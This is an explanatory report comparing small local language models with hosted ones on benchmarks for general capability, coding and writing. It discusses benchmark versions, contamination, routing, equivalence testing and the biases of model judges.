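When a simulated router makes a mistake, it always sends the question to the large model, which wastes electricity but never makes the answer worse. A router that is right 80% of the time therefore keeps almost exactly 80% of the savings. A real router will also sometimes send a hard question to a small model, and the user will get a bad answer.

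Most of the energy savings also come from using smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge. Their batching results suggest that a data centre running the same models would use even less energy. Saving electricity overall is therefore a weak reason to run a model at home, though privacy or working offline may be a good one.

### How many months behind

The gap can also be measured in time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used data up to August 2025 and found that the best open models that run on a single top-of-the-range gaming card matched what frontier models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 and has enough memory for compressed models of about 33 billion parameters. Many of the strongest models in the comparison were close to that size, so the estimate is not specifically about models that fit on a laptop.

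Among the models under 20 billion parameters in the data behind the estimate, Qwen3 14B had the highest overall score, 45 on the version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in use at the time. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 43 in September 2024, and its o1 had scored 52 that December. In August 2025, the best small model was therefore about 8 to 11 months behind, which is within Epoch's range. GPT-5 had reached 69 by then, so a lag of less than a year can still mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly.

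The lag also depends on the test. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters, came out in December 2024 and scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. That beat the 54% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier. But Phi-4 did worse on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. Its rating of 1,258 was below the 1,275 of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which put it at least 18 months behind on that measure.

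LMArena's ratings work like those in chess, so a difference converts into an expected share of wins:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated 1,340, which is 82 points above Phi-4 and means people would prefer Claude's reply about 62% of the time. Voters also reward tone and layout, so the votes may understate Phi-4's ability in science. But someone who chose Phi-4 expecting it to equal Claude because of its exam score would probably have been disappointed in everyday use. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months.

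### Index scores and their versions

The Intelligence Index combines several tests into one number, and Artificial Analysis regularly replaces tests that have become too easy, so scores from different versions are not comparable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 49 in Epoch's 2025 data and about 24 in Artificial Analysis' comparison of April 2026, although the model had not changed. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1.1, and 51 on version 4.3 in September. Comparing the old 49 with the new 51 would wrongly suggest that a model small enough for a home computer had nearly caught up with one of the best hosted models.

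The scores in the next table all date from March and April 2026, when version 4.0 appears to have been in use.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 32 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 42 |
| **Hosted** | | |
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting (August 2025) | undisclosed | 39 |
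| GPT-5, medium reasoning setting (August 2025) | undisclosed | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (current at the time) | undisclosed | 57 |

The 9B model was well behind the best hosted models and also behind GPT-5 on its low setting. Hosted models have improved since. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led version 4.3 in September 2026 with 53, which is lower than 57 only because the tests had become harder. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place after the change to version 5 in October.

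Equal totals can hide large differences. Qwen3.5 27B led GPT-5 on its medium setting by 55 to 46 on multi-step tasks, but scored −42 to GPT-5's −10 on AA-Omniscience, where a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. Raschka gives another example from version 5.0, where Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 combines 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. An office manager would learn more from the knowledge-work score than from the total.

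The current tests are also much harder than everyday work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the largest weights in version 5.0.1, 15% each, to four tests. One consists of 91 business tasks from projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files and up to 500 steps per task. The others involve changing open-source programs, doing scientific work in a command-line window, and answering 3,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best hosted model scored 33.2% on a test that requires answers from long professional documents and gives credit only if every detail is right. A small model's low score on a test this hard is weak evidence about whether it can shorten an email.

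The newest scores for small models are on a different scale, the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory. That method comes from school testing, where it allows comparisons between pupils who sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains for a similar index. In its usual form, the method assumes that

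expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the known results together. A model that took only hard tests then isn't penalised for its low scores.

In November 2026, K2 Horizon 7B led Artificial Analysis' list of models under 20 billion parameters with a Progress Index of 263, just above the 254 of Gemma 4 31B, which has more than four times the parameters. Qwen3.8-27B reached 303 on its highest reasoning setting. Among models of up to 4 billion parameters, Artificial Analysis gives K2 Horizon 3.7B 242, MiniCPM5-2B 221, LFM3-1.7B 216 and Granite 4.2 3B 191. These two lists contain only open-weight models, so they show which small model is strongest but not how far it trails the hosted ones. A score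 of 263 also doesn't mean a model is 87% as good as one with 303.

### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Most well-known tests are public. People post the questions and answers on websites, and a developer who copies much of the web for training copies them too. A larger model that has memorised some answers can also pass them on in the solutions it writes to train a smaller one.

When test answers leak into training data, the gap between a weaker and a stronger model can look smaller than it is. If a model can solve 60% of a test and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the questions, it gets that fifth right and solves 60% of the rest, so it scores 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68%. A stronger model that can solve 90% would score 92% with the same leak, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. However, a small model can memorise less, so the leak may help it less than this example assumes.

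A developer can tune a model to a test without leaked questions by training it on similar ones. A developer can also make several versions of a model and publish the one with the highest score. The model may get better at the kind of questions on the test without improving much at anything else.

The most direct way to detect either problem is to write new questions in the same style and see how far each model's score falls. If a small model drops from 70% to 60% and a hosted one from 90% to 86%, the small model may have relied more on leaked answers, but the new questions may also just be slightly harder, which usually lowers a weaker model's score more. Older models can help distinguish these explanations. If a model finished its training before the public test appeared, its training data can't include the test questions, so it should score the same on both sets if they are equally hard.

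The scores that Epoch AI collected contain some indirect evidence that certain small models may have been tuned to one test. Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, ahead of GPT-4o's 49%, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where GPT-4o scored 74%. Tencent's 7B model and Xiaomi's MiMo, which has about 8 billion parameters, show the same pattern, with about 60% on GPQA Diamond and 58% to 59% on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3 14B had a similar score on GPQA Diamond but 77% on MMLU-Pro. Tuning to one test would produce such uneven results, but they could also arise if the developers had measured the two scores under different settings, for example with reasoning on for one and off for the other. The pattern doesn't hold for every small model, since an 8B model that DeepSeek trained on the output of a larger one scored 61% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro.

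According to VentureBeat, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index dropped MMLU-Pro, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and LiveCodeBench, public tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing. MMLU-Pro is one of the four sets in the Stanford study. Some of the newer tests that Artificial Analysis uses are private, including 657 office-software tasks written by the automation company Zapier.

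A private test is harder to train on, although testing a hosted model still means sending the questions to its provider. A business can use its past records as a private test by running a local model on last year's emails or invoices and comparing the results with what the staff decided, without sending the records outside the business.

### When a test finds no difference

Suppose the shop from the first section tries a small model and a hosted model on the same 100 old emails, so that neither gets an easier batch. Only the emails that one model sorts correctly and the other gets wrong help to decide which model is better.

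The models disagree on five emails, and the hosted model is right on all five. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability that the hosted model would be right on all five would be 0.5^5, or about 0.031. The p-value is twice that, 0.0625, because it also includes the probability that the other model would be right on all five. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05, so they could truthfully report that this test found "no significant difference".

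The test was too small to show that the models are equally good. The hosted model scored five points higher, which on 1,000 emails a day would mean 50 more misfiled. With only five disagreements between the models, the result could not have been statistically significant even if all five favored the same model. Six disagreements, all favoring the same model, would have given p = 0.031.

To show that a small model is good enough, the shop needs to ask a different question. Before the test, it decides how large a gap it could accept, say two points. Then it works out the range of gaps that fit the results:

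gap ± 1.645 × √(h + s − (h − s)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Here n is the number of emails, h is how many only the hosted model got right, s is how many only the small model got right, and the gap is (h − s) ÷ n. The factor 1.645 gives a 90% interval, which is the usual choice for a test of equivalence at the 5% level. If the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points, the shop can treat the models as equivalent for this purpose. The table shows three invented results. (The formula is only approximate for the first, because it has so few disagreements.)

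| Emails | Only hosted model right | Only small model right | Gap (points) | p-value | 90% interval (points) | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.06 | 1.4 to 8.6 | not shown |
| 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.28 | −0.4 to 2.4 | not shown |
| 4,000 | 160 | 120 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.3 to 1.7 | yes |

With 1,000 emails the difference is far from statistically significant, but the shop can't rule out a gap of more than two points. With 4,000 emails the hosted model is significantly better, but the small model still meets the shop's standard. If the shop only cares whether the small model is worse, it can ignore the lower end of the interval.

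A margin of two points would be far too wide for the reports of overheating chargers. Even if a model sorts 300 charger reports without error, its true error rate could be as high as 1%, because a model with that error rate would sort 300 reports correctly about 5% of the time. To show at least 99.9% accuracy with the same confidence, the shop would need the model to sort about 3,000 charger reports without error.

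## Coding

Code is easier to grade than an email because a program can run it and check the result. On these tests, a good small model completes a line of code as well as some models ten times its size. Small models fall further behind larger ones as the task depends on more of the project.

### Completing a line

Code editors suggest how to finish a line while the programmer is typing. A language model reads the code before and after the cursor and fills the gap, usually with 8 to 12 tokens. Thangarajah and colleagues tested 29 open-weight coding models on this task, with 0.5 to 480 billion parameters. Their main test removes single lines from 164 short Python functions, which gives 1,033 tasks. A completion counts as correct if the finished function passes its unit tests, small programs that call the function and check what it returns. A harder test removes pieces of solutions to programming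 contest problems.

The table shows the percentage of Python tasks each model got right. The 3B and 7B models ran at about 4 bits per parameter.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Single lines | Contest code: library calls | Contest code: blocks | Contest code: conditions and loops | Typical time per single line (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 3 | 64.7 | 26.0 | 23.1 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
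| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7 | 54.0 | – | – | – | 0.19 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 32 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 32.7 | 15.3 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 480 | 72.3 | 67.4 | 41.7 | 46.1 | 0.17 |

Size alone was a poor predictor of performance on single lines. The 3B model matched the 32B one and easily beat CodeLlama 34B, an older model that got 31.8%. It also beat Qwen3-Coder-Next, an 80B model trained to work as an agent, which got 41.1%. Oddly, the 3B model also beat the 7B model from its own family, but this probably doesn't mean that it is better at programming. In the researchers' illustrative test of six small functions of increasing difficulty, the 7B model got all six right and the 3B model got only three.

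The single-line test probably also understates the largest model's ability. On about 14% of the tasks, only the 3B model was right, mostly because the 480B model had indented a simple line wrongly, which an editor could correct automatically. The functions have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. On the contest code, the 480B model scores 19 to 45 points higher than the 3B model.

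A suggestion has to appear within about 0.2 seconds to keep up with typing. The 3B model's suggestions appeared within that time on a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory. Stored at 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 2 gigabytes, so a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second could generate at most 50 tokens per second. A ten-token completion on that laptop would take at least 0.2 seconds, plus the time to process the surrounding code.

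### Passing hard completions to a larger model

A company can use the small model for most completions and send the rest to a larger model on its own servers. The method that Thangarajah and colleagues propose, SynConfRoute, makes this decision after the small model has written its answer. It first calculates a confidence score from the probabilities the model gave to the first three tokens it wrote:

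confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)^(1/3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.76. With a threshold of 0.7, the completion passes this check. The program then inserts the completion into the surrounding code and runs a parser to check that the whole file is syntactically valid. For Python, this takes less than a thousandth of a second. If either check fails, the program sends the request to the larger model.

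The researchers used 200 of the tasks to choose the threshold and the other 833 to test the method.

| Method | Right (%) | Completions kept on the programmer's machine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3B model only | 63.3 | 100 |
| 480B model only | 71.5 | 0 |
| Confidence check | 72.5 | 68 |
| Confidence and syntax checks | 78.9 | 58 |
| Always choosing a model that is right, if there is one | 85.2 | – |

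The 3B model produced 563 completions with high confidence, of which 397 were right and 166 wrong. The parser rejected 77 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. The other 89 were valid code that did the wrong thing, so about 18% of the completions that SynConfRoute kept were wrong. The researchers also tried stricter automatic checks, but these either rejected correct completions or made almost no difference.

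Together the two models beat the 480B model by seven points, but much of that lead comes from the 480B model's indentation mistakes. The reduction in server use is a more reliable result, at least for simple lines. The small model helps less on harder code. On a task that involved filling in C++ library calls, none of its 52 completions was valid code, and SynConfRoute sent every request to the larger model.

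### Functions and short scripts

To write a whole function, the model has to plan several steps with less surrounding code to guide it. LiveCodeBench tests this with programming-contest problems and records when each was published, so testers can choose problems newer than a model's training data. In the compression tests described earlier, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved about three quarters of the problems. AICrier's *Qwen3.8 Coder390 Tames Runaway Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B, a model just above the 20-billion line, scored 83 out of 100. Thirteen of its answers reached a limit of 94,000 tokens, so most of the 17 failures may have been unfinished answers. A version with extra training to keep its reasoning short had three answers cut off and solved 90.

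These results are weak evidence of how well the models write everyday scripts. No hosted model attempted the same problems under the same conditions, and it is unclear whether the problems were newer than the models. Contest problems also specify the right output exactly, which people rarely do when they ask for a script to tidy a folder of invoices.

Scripts for specialised software are harder, because the model has seen few examples of the commands. Singh and Vempati (2026) tested this in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* with particle-physics programs that need input in their own strict format. They gave five requests to each of 42 model set-ups, from small local models to hosted frontier ones. When the models wrote the commands themselves, 21 of the 210 answers passed. When the models only filled in named fields, such as the beam energy, and ordinary software wrote the commands, 159 passed.

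The scoring was more lenient towards the named fields because it ignored stray formatting around them. Singh and Vempati rescored both kinds of answer under the same lenient rule for 17 local set-ups. The models passed 11 of 85 when they wrote commands and 72 of 85 when they filled in fields, so most of the improvement did not come from the lenient scoring. The same method should work in an office. If an old accounting program has its own command language, the model can supply the account number and dates, and a short fixed program can write the commands.

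### How repository tests work

Fixing a bug in a file the programmer has already found is harder than writing a short script, because the model has to understand someone else's code before changing it. The best-known tests also require the model to find the right file. One of them, SWE-bench, uses real bug reports from public software projects. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, the model receives the report and the project's code and writes a set of changes, called a patch. The testing software applies the patch and runs the project's tests, and the bug counts as resolved only if all of them pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people have checked.

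Models usually attempt these problems as agents. The model outputs a request to read a file or run a command, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's context window before its next step. One attempt can take more than 100 steps. Someone who pastes the right file into a chat has already done part of the work, so SWE-bench scores may understate how well a model can give that kind of help. But a model in a plain chat window can't run the tests.

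DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, uses larger tasks. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so the solutions aren't in the projects' public history, and each task has its own checking program. An agent attempts every task four times without internet access, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. Running out of time or context counts as a failure. Datacurve reports that its reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. Version 1.1 grades the submitted code in a fresh copy of the project and drops some unreliable tests, but *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that these changes had little effect on the overall results.

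### What small models score on repositories

The best small models can now resolve most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The highest score below 20 billion parameters comes from *Ornith 1.5 9B*, ornith-ai's page for its coding model, which is built on existing open models. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on programming tasks to improve two Qwen3.5 models. The Gemma 4 12B scores come from a model page on AlphaNeural. For models just above 20 billion parameters, the table combines KIberblick's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) with the SWE-bench Pro score in 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026). Terminal-Bench tests agents on jobs they must do by typing commands. All scores are percentages, and most come from the models' developers.

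| Model | Total parameters (billions) | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 | 44.2 | 27.6 | 21.0 | AlphaNeural |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 47.4 | 25.0 | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 4B with extra training | 4 | 65.0 | 38.3 | – | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 53.2 | 31.3 | 21.3 | ornith-ai |
| Qwen3.5 9B with extra training | 9 | 65.7 | 39.6 | – | Liu and colleagues |
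| Ornith 1.5 9B | 9 | 70.6 | 47.5 | 46.2 | ornith-ai |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 42.1 | ornith-ai |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 77.8 | 61.7 | 73.0 | KIberblick, 凤凰网科技 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 | 79.2 | – | 71.6 | KIberblick |

Small models have improved quickly at coding. Qwen3 8B, released in 2025, resolved 9.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in one test, according to *ANTE* (2026), and 15.8% in another. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) raised the second figure to 24.1% with extra training. Qwen3.5 9B resolves more than half without that extra training. For comparison, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists 74.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading hosted models of late 2025.

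But SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of how close small models are to the best hosted ones. Its problems and solutions are public, and OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on it in February 2026. Ornith 1.5 9B trails Qwen3.8-27B by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, 14 on SWE-bench Pro and 27 on Terminal-Bench. The testers used different set-ups, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the 9B model clearly falls further behind on the less familiar tests.

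SWE-bench Pro also has more than one version. The two models that Liu and colleagues trained scored 59.7% and 70.2% on the second version, 21 and 31 points higher than on the first. Comparing Pro scores therefore requires knowing which version they come from.

On DeepSWE v1.1, Inkling 2 Mini resolves 48.2% of tasks and Qwen3.8-27B resolves 42.2%. Both scores are higher than those of some hosted models from earlier in the year. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* copies a June leaderboard that lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 12%. The best current models score much higher. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* ranks Meta's Muse Wonder first with 79.0%, a score that Meta reported in October 2026. ornith-ai describes how it ran DeepSWE but gives no score for its 9B model.

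Even the best models often fail at work that resembles a professional programmer's. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades whether a change is good enough to go into a real project, and gives no credit for a change that fails an essential requirement. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition found that open models had much more room for improvement. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested models on private code from real companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8%, although the test has only ten tasks. A small model that scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified therefore can't necessarily do 70% of a programmer's job.

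### How much the agent software matters

The same model can score very differently depending on the program that gives it tools and passes messages back and forth. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, compared the SWE-bench Verified scores published by developers with the scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Devstral Small 2, a 24B model, scored 68% according to its developer and 56.4% on the leaderboard, while gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% and 26%.

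In the logs for gpt-oss-120b, Mavrin found 860 attempts to use `apply_patch`, an editing tool that OpenAI had trained the model with but the leaderboard's agent software didn't provide. Mavrin then worked out which tools the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with about 21 billion parameters, had been trained to use, supplied them, and used the message format from its training. With these changes, gpt-oss-20b resolved 60.4% of the tasks, close to the 60.7% that OpenAI had published.

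The effect isn't always so large. Liu and colleagues report that FrogNano, a 4B model, scored 61.5% with its developers' software and 56.4% with a common open alternative. Ornith 1.5 9B scored 46.2% and 47.0% on Terminal-Bench with two different agents. But developers often publish scores without describing the set-up, a practice Marie (2026) complains about in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. If a small model does badly as a coding agent, it makes sense to try the software its developer recommends before replacing the model.

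### Why longer jobs widen the gap

An agent's mistakes affect its later steps. If it misidentifies the function that calculates the tax on an order, it may edit the wrong file, see the tests fail and then add more code to work around the failure. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right, another gets 97%, and any wrong step ruins the job. The first model would finish a 30-step job 74% of the time (0.99^30) and the second 40% (0.97^30). As with long written solutions, a model can catch some of its mistakes, but a weaker one will probably catch fewer.

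Everything the agent reads also takes up context. Mavrin notes that coding agents need room for 128,000 tokens or more, so a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory is too small to run gpt-oss-20b as an agent, even though the model itself fits. On the model's high reasoning setting, runs often overflowed even that much context. Mavrin restarted them until they finished, but they would have counted as failures on DeepSWE.

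Long jobs are slow on a home computer too. On the June leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an average of 134 steps and wrote 76,000 tokens per task. At the speeds given earlier, a dense 27B model on an Apple M5 Pro laptop would take over an hour to write that much, not counting the time to read files. Inkling 2 Mini should be several times faster. In Artificial Analysis' tests, which covered more than coding, the hosted version of Inkling 2 Mini took 9 minutes per task, compared with 38 for hosted Qwen3.8-27B. Both scored 20. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Luna scored 28 on the same tests and cost 15 cents per task, compared with 59 cents for hosted Inkling 2 Mini.

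### Errors that show and errors that don't

Some mistakes are obvious. Code with a missing bracket won't run, and a call to a function that doesn't exist stops the program with an error message. An agent that keeps reasoning until it reaches its token limit produces nothing.

Code that runs but does the wrong thing is more dangerous than code that fails to run. In the short functions that Thangarajah and colleagues tried, the 3B model used the wrong variable name or left out part of the logic. Singh and Vempati give the example of a physics script that enters the total collision energy as the energy of each beam, so the simulation runs normally but at twice the intended energy. In an office, a database query that matches orders to deliveries might count an order twice because it arrived in two parcels. The sales report would look fine, but the total would be too high.

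Automatic tests catch many of these errors, but only if they check the right things. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 training tasks whose tests could tell the original faulty code from the official fix. In nearly a third of the tasks, a plausible but wrong patch still passed. Tests can also reject correct code. Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro found that its tests had a false-positive rate of 8% (accepting bad solutions) and a false-negative rate of 25% (rejecting good ones).

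Tests can catch code that runs but gives wrong results. Suppose a developer asks a small model for 100 short scripts, and 70 are right on the first try. Of the other 30, 14 stop with an error and 16 run but give wrong results, about the same split as among SynConfRoute's confident mistakes. Without tests, the developer sees only the 14 crashes, while tests also catch 12 of the 16 wrong results. If the developer shows the model each of these failures once and it fixes half of them, the developer ends up with 77 correct scripts without tests and 83 with them.

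| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the first try | 70 | 70 |
| Failures the developer can see | 14 | 26 |
| Fixed after one round of feedback | 7 | 13 |
| Right in the end | 77 | 83 |
| Still failing, and the developer knows | 7 | 13 |
| Wrong, but seems to work | 16 | 4 |

The tests raise the final pass rate only from 77% to 83%, but they cut hidden errors from 16 to 4. About one in six of the 93 scripts that seem to work without tests is wrong, compared with about one in 22 of the 87 that seem to work with tests. If a hosted model got 90 scripts right on the first try and the same share of its mistakes were hidden, it would leave about five hidden errors without tests, which is close to what the small model leaves with good tests.

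Coding agents can run tests and return the failures to the model automatically, so another round of corrections takes the developer little effort, though writing good tests takes more. The developer can ask the model to write them, but if it misunderstood what "net sales" meant in the script, it will probably make the same mistake in the tests. It is safer for the developer to work out the right answer by hand for a few typical cases and one or two awkward ones, such as an order that arrived in two parcels.

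## Writing and summarising

Researchers score writing by asking people or a language model to choose the better of two texts, by using a program to check whether a text follows instructions such as a word limit, or by comparing each statement in a summary with the source.

Each method misses something. Suppose the shop's manager pastes in notes about a late kettle and asks for an apology of under 100 words that promises a refund within five days. One model writes a warm 140-word email that promises the refund within three days. Another writes a stiff 90-word email with the right deadline. Many people would choose the first email if they hadn't read the notes carefully. Checking the word count would rule out the first email, but not a rude email or a short one with the wrong deadline. Comparing each statement with the notes would catch the wrong deadline, but not an email that left out the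 refund.

### Which text people prefer

Arena (2026), the voting website formerly called LMArena, had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models by 22 November. Google's hosted Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating, 1,527, and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B had 1,305. Under the rating formula, people would prefer Gemini's reply to Granite's about 78% of the time. On Arena's creative writing list, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,525 and Granite had 1,266, so people would prefer Claude's reply about 82% of the time.

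Small models differ a good deal from one another. The table shows their ranks, with 1 as the best.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Rank, all chat | Rank, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 244 | 211 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | about 8 | 276 | 251 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 295 | 282 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 8 | 304 | 336 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3 | 305 | 335 |
| Phi-4 | about 15 | 331 | 330 |
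| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 84 | 94 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 | 107 | 116 |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 21 | 278 | 314 |
| **Hosted** | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | undisclosed | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | undisclosed | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | undisclosed | 236 | 203 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | undisclosed | 277 | 256 |

In both lists, Gemma 3 12B ranks between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so voters like its writing about as much as that of a leading hosted model from two years ago. Size explains little of the order among the small models. The 3B and 8B versions of Granite 4.2 are next to each other in both lists, and Phi-4, although it did well on science exams, ranks below both Granite models for general chat.

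A vote doesn't record whether the losing reply was good enough to send. Most voters are also judging a chat reply on the spot, so the ratings provide little evidence about a ten-page report that a colleague has to act on.

### How model judges differ from people

Collecting votes takes a long time, so many published writing scores come from a language model acting as judge. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, for example, each model answers 32 prompts three times. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, the judge scores the answers against a list of criteria and compares them in pairs.

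Model judges often agree with people about which text is better, but they can exaggerate how much better it is. In *MADE* (2026), human experts and a model judge compared reports that three systems wrote about language models' weaknesses. They agreed on 79.4% of the comparisons and ranked the systems in the same order. But the best system won 96.2% of its comparisons according to the judge and 87.9% according to the experts.

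Length strongly affects model judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a correlation between ratings of wordiness and actual text length of 0.87 for model judges and 0.44 for people, where 1 would be a perfect match. People seem to consider whether the words were needed. Model judges also tend to give longer texts better marks, according to earlier research reviewed in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), and swapping the order of two answers can change which one wins.

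Researchers have also found that language models acting as judges give higher marks to their own writing. This is hard to interpret, because a strong model's text may be better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models chose sets of requirements for a story from a shared pool, then rated their own and each other's choices. The models didn't favour their own choices when they didn't know who had made them. When the researchers added labels, the models gave higher scores to choices labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false.

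Hiding the names therefore removes one source of bias. But the judges in that experiment were shown no prose, so judges may still favour a familiar style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family. This bias could inflate the scores of a small model trained on text from the judge or another model in the same family.

The choice of judge can also change which small model ranks higher. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a 4B model trained for writing. Four human experts and four model judges scored texts from this model and its competitors without being told which model had written each one. The training improved the model's scores across evaluators, but its rank against some competitors depended on the judge.

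IBM reports scores of 37.8 for Granite 4.1 3B, 69.0 for the 8B version and 71.0 for the 30B version on ArenaHard, a chat test judged by a model. By this measure, the 8B version is much better at chat than the 3B. Arena's human voters saw almost no difference between the 3B and 8B versions of Granite 4.2. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models are from different generations, but they are a good reason not to choose a writing model on a model judge's score alone.

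### Following instructions

A program can check whether a model followed some instructions, without a judge. IFEval tests models on requests with conditions such as a minimum number of words or a required keyword. IFBench uses less familiar conditions, and MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and facts over several turns of conversation. The table combines results from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, with results that Alibaba Cloud published for hosted models from late 2025. The makers of those hosted models have since replaced them. All scores are percentages.

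| Model | Total parameters (billions) | IFEval | IFBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 89.8 | 59.2 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 91.5 | 64.5 | 54.5 |
| **Above the 20-billion line** | | | | |
| gpt-oss-20b | about 21 | 88.2 | 65.1 | 40.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 | 88.9 | 69.0 | 45.3 |
| **Hosted** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | undisclosed | 90.9 | 58.0 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 93.5 | 70.4 | 64.2 |
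| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 94.8 | 75.4 | 57.9 |

Qwen3.5 9B scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on two of the instruction-following tests and much higher on IFBench, but it is probably not the better writer. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks 33rd in Arena's creative-writing list, so the tests must measure something much narrower than what readers like. They are still useful for choosing a model for jobs with strict requirements, such as writing product descriptions of a fixed length.

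Real requests often contain several conditions. Granite 4.1 8B scores 87.1% on IFEval. If a model followed each instruction 87% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would follow all four instructions in a request only 57% of the time (0.87^4). *IBM* (2026), a test of the same model by the recruitment-software company Recruitly, included rewriting a support reply. The model had to keep the facts, use the customer's first name, leave out an internal note and return the text as JSON. It failed that job and passed 8 of the 16 overall. This is one company's test, but its requirements are closer to office work than a keyword check is.

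Very small models also have trouble keeping to length limits. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) found that the smaller models in the Qwen2.5 family wrote summaries that were much too short or too long more often than the larger ones did.

### Statements the source doesn't support

A summary is unfaithful if it contains something that the source doesn't support. To measure this in detail, a person or program splits the summary into separate statements and looks for each one in the source:

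unsupported share = unsupported statements ÷ all statements

Many published figures give the share of summaries with at least one unsupported statement, which is much larger than the share of statements that are unsupported. If each statement has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with ten statements has a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99^10) of containing at least one.

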